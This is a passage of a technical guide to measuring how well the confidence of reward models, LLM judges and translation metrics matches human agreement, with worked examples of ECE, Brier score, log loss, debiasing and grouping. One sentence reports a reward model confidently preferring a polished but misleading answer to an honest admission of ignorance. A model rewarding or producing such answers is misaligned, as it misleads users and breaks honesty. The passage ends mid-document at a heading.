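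The verdict token's probability also means little if the judge explains its reasoning first. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that the judge has already decided in its explanation, and the verdict token only copies that decision. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write an analysis and a verdict in a fixed format. On three public datasets, the verdict token had a probability above 0.999 in at least 99.4% of cases. That probability can't show whether the judge might have reached the opposite verdict after a different explanation.

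Drawing repeated samples can. The tester runs the same prompt n times with some randomness and uses the share of runs that gave the most common verdict:

confidence = (runs with the most common verdict) / n

This requires n runs of the judge instead of one, and small samples give coarse results. A judge that would choose A in 90% of all runs still has about a one-in-three chance of choosing it ten times out of ten. More seriously, the share measures only how consistent the judge is. A judge that always picks the longer answer will choose the same answer every time, whether or not people agree with it.

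The cheapest method that works with every provider is to ask for a percentage. If the target is a random reader's choice, the prompt should ask "what share of readers would prefer A?" The question "how sure are you that your choice is correct?" refers to a different event. The prompt should also explain that, with two answers, 50% is a guess, so picking A with 30% confidence is inconsistent. Models tend to favour a few round numbers and state percentages that are too high.

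The tester needs to decide how to handle unusable replies before seeing the results. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, kept such replies and gave them a neutral score of 0.5. Dropping them would make a model look better than it is if it declines to answer mainly on hard cases.

### The storage trap

Preference datasets usually store the human-preferred answer first in each pair. If a tester computes the probability that the first answer wins and checks it against the human labels, the first answer will have won every time. This makes a reliability plot uninformative. The plot groups verdicts by confidence and shows the agreement rate in each group, so a calibrated scorer's points should lie on the diagonal, but here they all lie at 100%.

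The small-gap scorer has 62% confidence in its choice on each of 100 pairs and is perfectly calibrated. In stored order, where the answer people preferred always comes first, it gives the first answer 62% on the 62 pairs where it agrees with people and 38% on the other 38. The apparent agreement rate is 100% in both groups, so the expected calibration error is 0.62 × 38 + 0.38 × 62, or about 47 points.

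One remedy is to enter every pair twice, once in each order, labeled 1 if the preferred answer comes first and 0 if it comes second. The 62% group then contains 62 entries labeled 1 and 38 labeled 0, as it should. The tester must still count 100 pairs, not 200, when estimating how much of the result could be due to chance, because the second entry adds no new information.

The other remedy is to measure the confidence in whichever answer the scorer prefers:

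confidence = σ(|r(A) − r(B)|), outcome = 1 if people prefer the same answer, otherwise 0

Every verdict now has at least 50% confidence. The small-gap scorer has 100 verdicts at 62% confidence, and 62 of them are right. Exact ties need a rule, such as counting each as half right.

Storing the preferred answer first in every pair doesn't affect the Brier score. If the scorer gives the preferred answer 38%, the squared error is (0.38 − 1)² ≈ 0.38. The error is the same if the tester instead counts this as a wrong verdict with 62% confidence, because (0.62 − 0)² ≈ 0.38. But this order can ruin a fitted link between scores and confidence. If every label is 1 and the formula includes an added constant, the best fit is 100% confidence for every pair.

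In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) made an early check of this kind by plotting the accuracy of Anthropic's reward models against the size of the score gap, with the sigmoid on the same axes. The labels were crowdworkers' choices, and the test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs. Models trained only on judgments of helpfulness followed the sigmoid very closely, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. On a separate evaluation that included honesty, the largest model was confidently wrong three times, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance.

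### Averaging over both presentation orders

With a judge model, stored order can distort the verdicts themselves, because many judges favour an answer for its position in the prompt. If the tester always shows the human-preferred answer first, a judge that always picks the first answer will score 100%. Randomising the order removes this advantage on average but leaves the confidence in each verdict distorted. It is better to run each pair both ways and average:

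P(A over B) = ½ × [P(A, when A comes first) + P(A, when B comes first)]

If a judge gives answer A 90% when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, its averaged confidence in A is 65%. A judge that always gives the first answer 95% averages 50%, which is correct because its scores carry no information about the answers. Averaging requires a second call to the judge, which reward models that score each answer separately don't need.

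Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested how well confidence reveals verdicts that depend on the order of the answers. JEV is a commercial judge that returns a probability for each permitted label and writes no text. They ran it on 1,500 answer pairs from RewardBench and 350 from JudgeBench, whose hard questions each have one correct and one subtly wrong answer, and showed each pair in both orders. The verdict changed with the order on 95 pairs, and only three of those verdicts had a confidence of 90% or more. In single calls, 12–21% of JEV's wrong verdicts reached 90% confidence, against 25–41% for GPT-6 Astra, which stated its probabilities in text. Many of the benchmark labels record correctness, not preference.

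### How the methods compare on judge models

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared three measures of confidence (stated percentages, ten repeated samples and token probabilities) on JudgeBench's 350 pairs, which are labeled by objective correctness. It tested 14 models, eight of which have results for all three measures.

| Model | Accuracy (stated-percentage run) | ECE, stated percentage | ECE, repeated samples | ECE, token probability |
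|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 12% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26% | 35% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56% | 33% | 42% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39% | 47% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 50% | 36% | 48% | 51% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 47% | 54% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 27% | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 74% | 69% | 65% |

Stated percentages had the lowest error for six of the eight models, and lower error than repeated samples for nine of all 14. But lower error doesn't necessarily mean that a model's confidence distinguished its right verdicts from its wrong ones. GPT-4o was right half the time, and its stated percentages had an ECE of 39% and a Brier score of 0.40. A judge with the same accuracy would get the same figures by stating 89% for every pair, so GPT-4o's percentages were no more useful than a constant. They had lower error than its token probabilities because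 they were lower.

The accuracies at the bottom of the table are also odd. Guessing between two answers gives 50%, so a judge that is right 20% of the time would be highly accurate if one reversed its verdicts. Tian and colleagues don't explain these figures. Whatever pushed accuracy so low also inflated the calibration errors, so the table is better evidence of how the methods differ than of how overconfident the weakest models are.

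Combining judges worked better than any single judge's stated percentage. A confidence-weighted vote among the models reached 82% accuracy and an ECE of 8%. When Qwen3-235B read the other models' verdicts and explanations before giving its own, it reached 86% accuracy and an ECE of 6%. GPT-4o in the same role stayed at 50% accuracy and an ECE of 44%, so this method depends heavily on which model does the combining.

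ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested stated percentages more closely, though on answering questions and not on judging text. They gave 15 models 200 unpublished four-choice questions, three times each, and explained in the prompt that 25 meant a random guess. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day.

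Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, with accuracies of 76% and 83%. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105 with an accuracy of 71%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, despite being one of the newer models. Its answers clustered near 25% or above 80%.

Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always says 25%. Even a model that is right 69% of the time and always says 69% would do worse than this baseline, scoring 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost exactly that accuracy and score, so its percentages were about as useful as always saying 69%. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would clearly have scored better by always stating their own accuracy.

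The prompt can considerably change the percentages a judge states. Hsiao tested ten models on 2,700 cases in which they judged whether a text was faithful to its source. With an ordinary prompt, calibration error was 8–18%. Warning the judge that it had been overconfident in the past reduced the error by about 4.5 points for older models and 3.6 for newer ones. On its own, asking the judge to argue both sides first made almost no difference to calibration. The warning is the same whether or not a model is overconfident, so the tester should check its effect on labelled cases.

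Hsiao also concludes that stated percentages now work better than token probabilities on the newest GPT models, but that comparison measured how well each method followed experts' ratings of summaries, not calibration. For token probabilities, it used G-Eval, which averages the possible grades, weighted by their token probabilities. Landesberg compared calibration directly, on pairs of chatbot answers. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities, again measured against released scores.

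Qi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite on data from their employer, the job site Indeed, where people had labelled about 476 outputs for each criterion. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities scored higher than its stated percentages on three of the four criteria with results for both. On whether a skill was relevant, for example, they scored 0.84 and the stated percentages 0.61. On the three public datasets, however, token probabilities scored only 0.37, 0.52 and 0.51. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) made a smaller comparison on 50 difficult science questions and found that no method was reliable by itself or clearly better than the rest.

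These findings are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, while calibration error depends on their size. Token probabilities can be far too high and still be higher for correct verdicts than for wrong ones. Corrections such as temperature scaling can then lower them all without changing their order, but they can't improve a poor order. A tester with enough labelled pairs to fit a correction should therefore choose the method with the highest AUROC, and one without them is usually safer with stated percentages. Either way, the tester should report calibration on different pairs from those used to choose the method.

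## Measuring the gap between confidence and agreement

For every pair, the tester now has the scorer's confidence in its preferred text and a label showing whether that preference matches the chosen human target. A single label can't show whether the confidence was right, so the tester pools the pairs and compares their average confidence with their rate of agreement.

Suppose a scorer judges 1,000 pairs and gives 200 verdicts at each of five confidence levels. One randomly chosen person labels each pair.

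| Confidence | Agreement rate | Gap | Standard error of agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 52% | 3 points | 3.5 points |
| 65% | 58% | 7 points | 3.5 points |
| 75% | 65% | 10 points | 3.4 points |
| 85% | 71% | 14 points | 3.2 points |
| 95% | 79% | 16 points | 2.9 points |

People agree with 650 of the 1,000 verdicts, so ranking accuracy is 65%. Average confidence is 75%.

### The reliability diagram

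A reliability diagram plots agreement against confidence.

1. The tester sorts the verdicts into groups with similar confidence.
2. For each group, the tester computes the average confidence and the agreement rate.
3. Each group becomes a point, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and agreement rate on the vertical axis. A calibrated scorer's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance.
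4. The tester adds an error bar to each point, using the standard error √(agreement rate × (1 − agreement rate) / number of verdicts), and prints the number of verdicts beside it.

In the example, all five points lie below the diagonal, so the scorer is overconfident, and the gap grows as its confidence rises. The 55% point is within one standard error of the diagonal, so its gap could easily be chance, but the 95% point is more than five standard errors away. The points also rise from left to right, so the scorer's confidence still helps distinguish more reliable verdicts from less reliable ones.

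If the tester enters every pair in both orders, the diagram gains a mirror image below 50%. An overconfident scorer then produces a line flatter than the diagonal, and an underconfident one produces an S-shaped curve, as *RewardUQ* points out.

### Expected calibration error

ECE reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group:

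ECE = sum over groups of (n_g / N) × |agreement rate_g − average confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of verdicts in group g and N is the total. In the example, ECE is (3 + 7 + 10 + 14 + 16) / 5 = 10 points, or 0.10.

ECE ignores the direction of the error, so it helps to also report average confidence minus accuracy. That difference is +10 points here, the same as ECE, because the scorer is overconfident in every group. A scorer that was overconfident by 10 points on half its verdicts and underconfident by 10 on the rest would have the same ECE but a difference of zero.

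Some researchers weight the gaps differently. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group, which would be 16 points here. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) adds an average that gives every group equal weight, however few cases it contains. Both measures can reveal a serious error in a rarely used range of confidence, but a group with few verdicts can also distort them.

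More seriously, ECE can't detect an uninformative scorer, such as the small-gap scorer that gave every pair 62%. Suppose someone replaces all 1,000 confidences in the example with 65%, the scorer's overall agreement rate. All the pairs then fall into one group whose confidence equals its agreement rate, so ECE drops from 0.10 to 0. But users can no longer tell the verdicts that people accept 79% of the time from those they accept 52% of the time.

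### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score doesn't need groups. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the person agrees and 0 if not:

Brier = (1/N) × sum over verdicts of (confidence − outcome)²

The example scorer gets 0.2307 and the constant 65% gets 0.2275. Lower is better, so the Brier score also prefers the constant, though only narrowly. Saying 50% every time would get 0.25. To see why the constant wins, the tester can split the score into three parts:

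Brier = calibration error − resolution + label uncertainty

- Calibration error is the weighted average of (average confidence_g − agreement rate_g)². It uses the same gaps as ECE, but squares them.
- Resolution is the weighted average of (agreement rate_g − overall agreement rate)². It is high when the groups differ widely in how often people agree.
- Label uncertainty is overall agreement rate × (1 − overall agreement rate). It is the score of a constant confidence equal to the scorer's accuracy.

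The split is exact when all the verdicts in a group have the same confidence, and otherwise leaves a small remainder.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Label uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example scorer | 0.0122 | 0.0090 | 0.2275 | 0.2307 |
| Constant 65% | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| Example scorer, perfectly corrected | 0 | 0.0090 | 0.2275 | 0.2185 |

The example scorer loses more through overconfidence than it gains by separating easy pairs from hard ones. Lowering its confidences to the true agreement rates would reduce its score to 0.2185, well below the constant's. The constant can't be improved this way because it has no resolution.

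The label uncertainty depends on how the tester enters the pairs. If the outcome is whether humans agree with the scorer's verdict, a scorer with 90% accuracy has a label uncertainty of only 0.09, which gives accurate scorers an advantage. If every pair appears in both orders, the overall rate is always 50% and label uncertainty is 0.25 for every scorer. The example scorer's resolution then rises to 0.0315, because it includes the benefit of ranking accuracy, while its Brier score stays at 0.2307. Resolution figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if the pairs were entered the same way in both.

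The Brier score also depends on the kind of label. On a pair that divides people 60–40, a scorer with the correct 60% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.24 against one person's choice, but 0 against the full split of votes. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* scores unfinished solutions and compares each score with a success rate, which it estimates by having a language model complete the solution many times. Its Brier scores can approach zero, unlike scores against single human votes, but they don't measure human agreement. The paper also uses a version that counts only overestimates, which suits a developer who worries mainly about rewarding bad work.

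### Log loss

Log loss averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the scorer gave to the person's actual choice:

log loss = −(1/N) × sum over verdicts of log(probability given to the chosen text)

For a reward model whose confidence is the sigmoid of the score gap, log loss is the Bradley-Terry loss that developers minimise in training. The example scorer's log loss is 0.678, and a perfect correction would lower it to 0.627. The constant's is 0.647. The example scorer is barely better than one that always assigns 50% confidence, which gets 0.693.

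Log loss penalizes extreme overconfidence much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong verdict adds a penalty of 3.0 at 95% confidence, 6.9 at 99.9%, and infinity at 100%, while its Brier penalty never exceeds 1. Log loss is therefore useful when a confident mistake would have serious consequences, but a single labeling error can dominate the average.

Judge models that express confidence through repeated samples can incur infinite losses, because ten identical verdicts out of ten give 100% confidence, and the human label may still disagree. One remedy is to add an imaginary vote to each side, which turns ten out of ten into 11 out of 12, or 92%. The tester should choose this adjustment before seeing the labels.

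The Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules, which means their expected value is lowest when the scorer states the true probability. If 60% of people prefer one text in a pair, the scorer gets the lowest expected value on either measure by stating 60% confidence in that text. Expected calibration error (ECE) isn't a proper scoring rule, because a scorer can lower it by giving the same confidence to pairs whose agreement rates it could tell apart.

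### How much of the gap is chance

Even a perfectly calibrated scorer has an ECE above zero on a finite test. In a group of 20 verdicts at 75% confidence, people might by chance agree with 13 or 17 instead of 15. ECE averages the sizes of these gaps across groups, whatever their direction, so they don't cancel out.

With five equal groups at the confidence levels in the example, a perfectly calibrated scorer has an expected ECE of about 0.07 on 100 pairs and 0.02 on 1,000. For confidences spread evenly between 50% and 100%, a rough rule is

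expected ECE under perfect calibration ≈ 0.32 × √(number of groups / number of pairs)

With ten groups and 350 pairs, the size of JudgeBench, the smallest error the test can detect is about 5%. The errors of 6% and 8% that Tian and colleagues found there for their best combinations of judges may therefore be close to that limit.

A tester can check whether chance explains the observed ECE by simulating a perfectly calibrated scorer. The simulation keeps the real scorer's confidences but draws each outcome at random, so that a verdict given with 75% confidence has a 75% chance of agreement. The tester runs it 1,000 times and calculates ECE each time. If hardly any simulated values are as large as the observed one, chance is an unlikely explanation. An ECE of 0.10 on the example's 1,000 pairs would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but on 100 pairs, a perfectly calibrated scorer would reach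 0.10 or more about 15% of the time.

The Brier score and log loss are averages over verdicts, so small samples make them noisy but don't bias them upward. The parts of the Brier score, however, are biased upward in small samples. On 100 pairs in five groups, a scorer whose confidence carried no information would have an apparent resolution of about 0.009, the same as the example scorer's.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias using artificial results with a known calibration error, which they generated from curves fitted to the confidences and accuracies of ten image classifiers. The most common form of ECE, with 15 groups of equal width, was often wrong, and its upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. In a separate simulation, detecting a true error of 2% required more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer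 than 500 cases, the test could reliably detect only errors above 10%. These simulations used squared gaps, and the exact numbers depend on how a scorer's confidences are distributed, but most human preference tests are small enough for these problems to be a concern.

A debiased estimate subtracts the squared gap that chance alone would be expected to produce in each group:

corrected squared gap = (average confidence − agreement rate)² − agreement rate × (1 − agreement rate) / (n_g − 1)

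In the example, this correction lowers the calibration part of the Brier score from 0.0122 to 0.0111. If the tester had seen roughly the same gaps on only 100 pairs, the subtraction would have been about 0.0115, leaving almost nothing. The corrected value can also be negative, which means the observed gap was smaller than chance would usually produce.

### Choosing the groups

Groups can have equal width, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, or equal size, with the same number of verdicts in each. The choice makes no difference in the example, but real scorers' verdicts often cluster at high confidence. Suppose 900 of 1,000 verdicts have more than 90% confidence. With five equal-width groups between 50% and 100%, the lower four share the other 100 verdicts, so their points will be noisy. The fifth combines confidences of 91% and 99.9%, which imply very different risks. Equal-size groups would divide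 the range above 90% more finely.

Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-sized groups gave less biased results for every type of grouped estimate they tried. The advantage was greatest where confidences were most concentrated near 100%.

Groups that are too broad can hide errors. Suppose people agree with 99% of the verdicts given at 91% confidence, but only 91% of those given at 99%. A group with equal numbers of each has an average confidence of 95% and an agreement rate of 95%, so its gap is zero. Narrower groups would reveal the problem but add noise. For N verdicts, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* uses log₂(N) + 1 equal-sized groups, rounded up, which gives 8 groups for 100 verdicts and 11 for 1,000.

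Roelofs and colleagues propose using the data to set the number of groups. They start with two equal-sized groups and keep adding more for as long as the agreement rate rises from each group to the next. Across their realistic simulations, this method's average bias was about a third smaller than that of the debiased estimate, although the debiased estimate did better for perfectly calibrated models. They also used their measure and the usual ECE to choose among three correction methods for each of ten classifiers. The usual ECE led to the best method for three classifiers, and their measure did so for seven.

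The method assumes that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, which is reasonable for most trained classifiers but sometimes false for judge models. On one public dataset, Qi and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini's wrong verdicts tended to have higher token probabilities than its right ones. The method would then stop at a single group, and its result would be only the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The tester should therefore look at the reliability diagram before using the method.

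### Pairs that share a prompt

The standard errors so far assume that the pairs are independent. Many test sets contain several pairs for each prompt, and a scorer that misinterprets a prompt will probably score all of its pairs incorrectly. Suppose the 1,000 pairs come from 250 prompts, with four pairs each, and the errors on pairs with the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The standard errors are then about 1.4 times as large, as if the test contained only about 530 independent pairs.

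Resampling whole prompts accounts for the correlation between pairs that share a prompt. The tester draws 250 prompts at random from the original 250, allowing repeats, and includes all four of a prompt's pairs each time it is drawn. The tester recalculates the result for each of 1,000 or more such draws and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of values. If a few people each labelled many pairs, the tester should also resample the people.

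Resampling works well for accuracy, the Brier score, log loss and the signed gap in each group. It works less well for ECE, because it adds to the noise already in the data and raises ECE further. Roelofs and colleagues similarly note that resampling can estimate how much a result varies but not how biased it is.

To compare two scorers, the tester should resample the difference between them on the same prompts. In the example, the constant's Brier score is better than the scorer's by 0.0032. Even if all 1,000 pairs are independent, that difference has a standard error of about 0.0047, so the test doesn't show which is better.

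### Choosing among more than two texts

Best-of-N sampling uses a scorer's confidence that one answer is the best of several. Thies and colleagues distinguish three kinds of calibration for such a scorer. Pairwise calibration concerns the probability that one text ranks above another, top-k calibration concerns which texts take the first k places and in what order, and full-ranking calibration concerns the order of the whole list. They prove that full-ranking calibration guarantees the other two, but neither pairwise nor top-k calibration guarantees the other.

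In a three-text counterexample, people are equally likely to rank the texts in any order. The scorer correctly gives 50% for every pair, but it gives the three texts 42%, 17% and 42% chances of being the best, when each should have 33%.

A scorer can also be right about each text's chance of being the best but wrong about pairs. Another scorer gives a one-third probability to each of the orders 1-2-3, 2-1-3 and 3-1-2. It correctly gives each text a one-third chance of being the best, but it gives text 1 a 67% chance of beating text 2, when the true figure is 50%. A developer who selects answers with best-of-N and uses score gaps to choose pairs for human review needs to test both kinds of confidence.

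Expected calibration error (ECE) becomes less informative as lists grow. Fifteen films have more than a trillion possible orders, so a model gives nearly all of them a probability close to zero, and the gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies are tiny even if the model is poor. Thies and colleagues suggest starting with pairs and moving to longer lists only if the error on pairs is acceptable. They treat an error above 0.1 as clear evidence that the scorer will also fail on longer lists. In their tests on film ratings and political party preferences, a method trained on pairs was well calibrated for pairs but poorly calibrated when they converted its probabilities into full rankings.

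They measured the top-1 calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, leaving out the Ties category. In their appendix, they define the probability that an answer is right as its score divided by the sum of the four scores. This gives valid probabilities only if "score" means e raised to the power of the model's output. They then pooled all four probabilities from every prompt and sorted them into ten equal-width groups.

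This calculation affects how to read the finding that accurate models also tend to be well calibrated. A model that gave every answer 25% would have an ECE of zero, so this measure, like ordinary ECE, can give a perfect score to a model that doesn't distinguish between answers. A model that always gives one answer 100% and is right on 80% of prompts has an ECE of 0.10, because a quarter of its probabilities are 100% and miss by 20 points, while three quarters are 0% and miss by 6.7 points. For any model that is always certain, ECE on this test is exactly half the error rate. The closer real reward models come to certainty, the more the link between calibration and accuracy results from the way ECE is calculated.

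The make-up of the benchmark may help explain why the link was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. By Malik and colleagues' counts, those two categories contain 343 of the 1,763 prompts, while safety and staying on topic, where the link was strongest, contain 945. If the calibration ranking came from all the prompts together, it mostly reflects the larger categories.

The labels in those larger categories don't come from a panel's preferences either. For safety, GPT-4o applied written rules about which requests to refuse, and Malik and colleagues checked every example by hand. For staying on topic, they created wrong answers by having a language model alter the prompt slightly, and checked the method rather than each example. The results therefore show how well reward models' confidence matches these labels, which is narrower than showing how well it matches human agreement.

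### Calibration errors reported for reward models

Three papers from 2026 report calibration errors for reward models that they trained themselves. The figures aren't directly comparable.

| Paper | What the labels record | Reported ECE | Correction fitted on the benchmark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardUQ* | Verified better answer in each RewardBench pair | Typically under 0.10 | No |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | Quality level of RewardBench answers, verified by GPT-4o and people | 0.106 and 0.052, against 0.267 for a baseline | None reported |
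| *WildReward* | Correct answer in each RM-Bench pair | 0.028 | Yes, on half of the data |

RewardBench takes many of its pairs from existing chat benchmarks, with labels that people have checked by hand, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). It also contains pairs of working and faulty code, and requests that a model should or shouldn't refuse. The labels follow the principle, stated in *RewardBench* (2024), that a good reward model should always prefer a verifiably better answer. A scorer that accurately predicted a 70–30 split among readers would therefore look underconfident on this benchmark.

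*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. The first trains 20 small scoring networks on top of a single language model. The second trains eight sets of small adjustments to the language model itself. The third, called dropout, switches off random parts of one network 20 times and records how the score changes. The fourth is a Bayesian method that estimates a range of plausible values for the weights in a single final layer.

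Each method gives an answer a score and an uncertainty, which together provide an upper and a lower bound. The bounds on two scores then give an upper bound on the probability that people prefer A to B:

upper bound on P(A over B) = σ(upper score of A − lower score of B)

To test these bounds, *RewardUQ* introduces an error that counts only violations. It groups the pairs by upper bound and calculates

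bound error = sum over groups of (n_g / N) × max(agreement rate_g − average upper bound_g, 0)

If a group's average upper bound is 80% and the agreement rate is 85%, the gap is 5 points. If the agreement rate is 70%, the gap is zero, because the rate is below the bound. Lower bounds give the same total, since every pair appears in both orders. A scorer could get a perfect result by always giving bounds of 0% and 100%, so a low bound error means little unless the bounds are also narrow.

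*RewardUQ* addresses this by also checking whether the two answers' score ranges overlap. It counts a verdict as confident if they don't. Its ranking score rewards confident right verdicts and penalises confident wrong ones. In the simplest version, a model that is confident on 40 of its 100 right verdicts and 2 of its 10 wrong ones scores 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The version used in the comparison also gives some weight to overall accuracy.

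No method was consistently best. The choice of starting language model mattered more than the choice of method, and starting from one already trained as a reward model usually improved accuracy. For two representative models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, all four methods had an ECE below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01. Most of the smaller model's probabilities were near 50%, and those further from 50% were slightly overconfident.

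The researchers chose the settings for these results partly for their calibration. Before ranking the candidates, they rejected those with an ECE above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01 on separate validation data, so the results don't show how well calibrated each method is without such selection. They also calculated errors within each of RewardBench's four categories and averaged them. Each category contains fewer pairs than the full benchmark, so chance inflates these averages more than it would inflate a single pooled ECE.

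*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a model to give each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The model's estimate of the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. A second version also learns from answers labeled bad, normal or good, and is trained to put each answer's ratings in the matching third of the scale.

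The calibration test grouped the ratings into the same three levels. The basic version had an ECE of 10.6% and an accuracy of 81.0%, compared with accuracies of 69.6% for the baseline and 90.9% for the version with quality labels. These accuracies seem to be for the quality levels, because in the paper's main results the basic version scores 91.3% and the version with quality labels 88.9% on RewardBench's usual pairwise test. The calibration test therefore measures how well a model recognises good and bad answers, which the version with quality labels was given extra training to do. It doesn't show whether that version's confidence in preferring one answer to another also improved.

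Most of the improvement in calibration may come from higher accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average confidence was 96% for the baseline, 92% for the basic version and 96% for the version with quality labels. The version with quality labels would then be about as confident as the baseline and better calibrated mainly because it was right more often. Users benefit from that, but it doesn't show that the model's confidence is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Measuring resolution would help show whether it is.

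*WildReward* learns from ordinary chatbot conversations instead of preference pairs. A language model reads each user's next message and sorts it into levels of satisfaction, from outright rejection to explicit praise. After removing unclear cases, the researchers had about 186,000 examples. The reward model's score is the level of satisfaction it expects, on a scale from 1 to 4. Like other scorers that predict ratings, the model needs a fitted link from score gap to confidence:

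confidence = σ(a × score gap + b)

On the half of RM-Bench's normal-difficulty pairs that the researchers didn't use to fit a and b, ECE was 2.76%, against 8.81% for an older reward model, ArmoRM. The fit didn't use the test labels, but both halves come from the same benchmark, so the 2.76% is the error left after a correction designed for this kind of data, not the reward model's raw calibration. With a set to zero and b chosen to match overall accuracy, the formula would give every pair the same confidence and could reach a similarly low ECE. In a test of 1,000 pairs in ten groups, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 3%, so differences smaller than that would be hard to interpret.

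Another result in the paper is better evidence that the score gaps are informative. When the researchers kept only verdicts with a gap above 0.2, about half remained, and 87% of those were right. Accuracy on all pairs was 77% for the smaller *WildReward* model and 78% for the larger one, so the discarded half must have been right only 67–70% of the time. That difference alone implies a resolution of at least 0.007, close to the 0.009 of the example scorer. Fitting a and b can't create this difference, because it comes from how the reward model ordered the pairs.

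## How large a score difference must be before people agree with it

Translation developers often decide whether a new system is better than the current one by running both on the same test set and scoring the outputs with a metric. If the new system leads by one point, for example, they need to know how often people also prefer the system that this metric puts one point ahead. A reliability diagram can show this, with each case being a pair of systems instead of a pair of texts. People agree with the metric if their average ratings put the same system first.

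### Single texts and whole systems

A metric can rank whole systems well even if it ranks single translations badly. Suppose system B is better than system A, and a metric scores B's translations 1 point higher on average. If the difference is normally distributed across sentences with a standard deviation of 10 points, the metric gives B's translation the higher score for only 54% of sentences. But over 1,000 sentences, the average difference has a standard error of 0.3 points, so the metric will almost certainly rank B first.

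Averaging doesn't remove an error that affects all of a system's output. Suppose the metric also adds 2 points for A's style, so B appears 1 point worse than A instead of 1 point better. B's translation now scores higher for 46% of sentences instead of 54%. That change is small, but the average scores will almost certainly put the wrong system first.

A score gap large enough to compare systems reliably can also be too small to compare single translations reliably. BLEURT-20 is a neural metric that compares a translation with a human-written one. Kocmi and colleagues estimated that people agree with 90% of its system rankings at a gap of 1.73 points on a 100-point scale. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) tested it on single translations from English to German and found that it matched expert ratings best when gaps of up to about 9 points were treated as ties.

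### From score gap to agreement rate

Kocmi and colleagues used a private Microsoft dataset to link score differences to human agreement. The dataset has direct human ratings for 6,530 pairs of translation systems and covers 94 languages.

1. They calculated the metric's score gap for each pair of systems.
2. For each size of gap, they took the 300 pairs with the closest gaps and found the share in which the human ratings put the same system first.
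3. They fitted a smooth curve to these shares:

agreement rate = c / (1 + e^(−b × gap))

b controls how quickly agreement rises with the gap, and c is the highest agreement rate the curve can reach. The table gives the gap at which each metric reaches a given rate of agreement, with all scores on a 100-point scale.

| Metric | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 1.39 | 2.34 | never | never |
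| ChrF | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 | never |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1.07 | 1.73 | 2.44 |
| COMET-22 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 1.53 |
| CometKiwi | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 1.18 |

ChrF is a formula like BLEU, but it counts shared sequences of characters instead of words. COMET-22 is a neural metric closely related to CometKiwi, but it also uses a human-written translation. A one-point lead implies more than 90% agreement with people on CometKiwi, but less than 65% on BLEU.

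The thresholds imply that c, the curve's upper limit, is about 0.99 for CometKiwi and 0.88 for BLEU. BLEU therefore disagrees with people on roughly one pair in eight, however large the score gap. The Bradley-Terry formula can't represent this limit because its probability always approaches 100% as the gap grows. However, at a gap of zero, Kocmi and colleagues' curve gives c/2, which is 44% for BLEU, when a tie should mean 50%. They call their choice of curve arbitrary and chose it partly for its shape, so its values for very small gaps mean little.

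Rescaling one metric to match another wouldn't solve the problem, because two metrics can rank the same systems in opposite orders. In one pair of systems from a 2023 competition, people preferred the one that scored 4.3 points higher on CometKiwi but 1 point lower on BLEU.

### Where the thresholds hold

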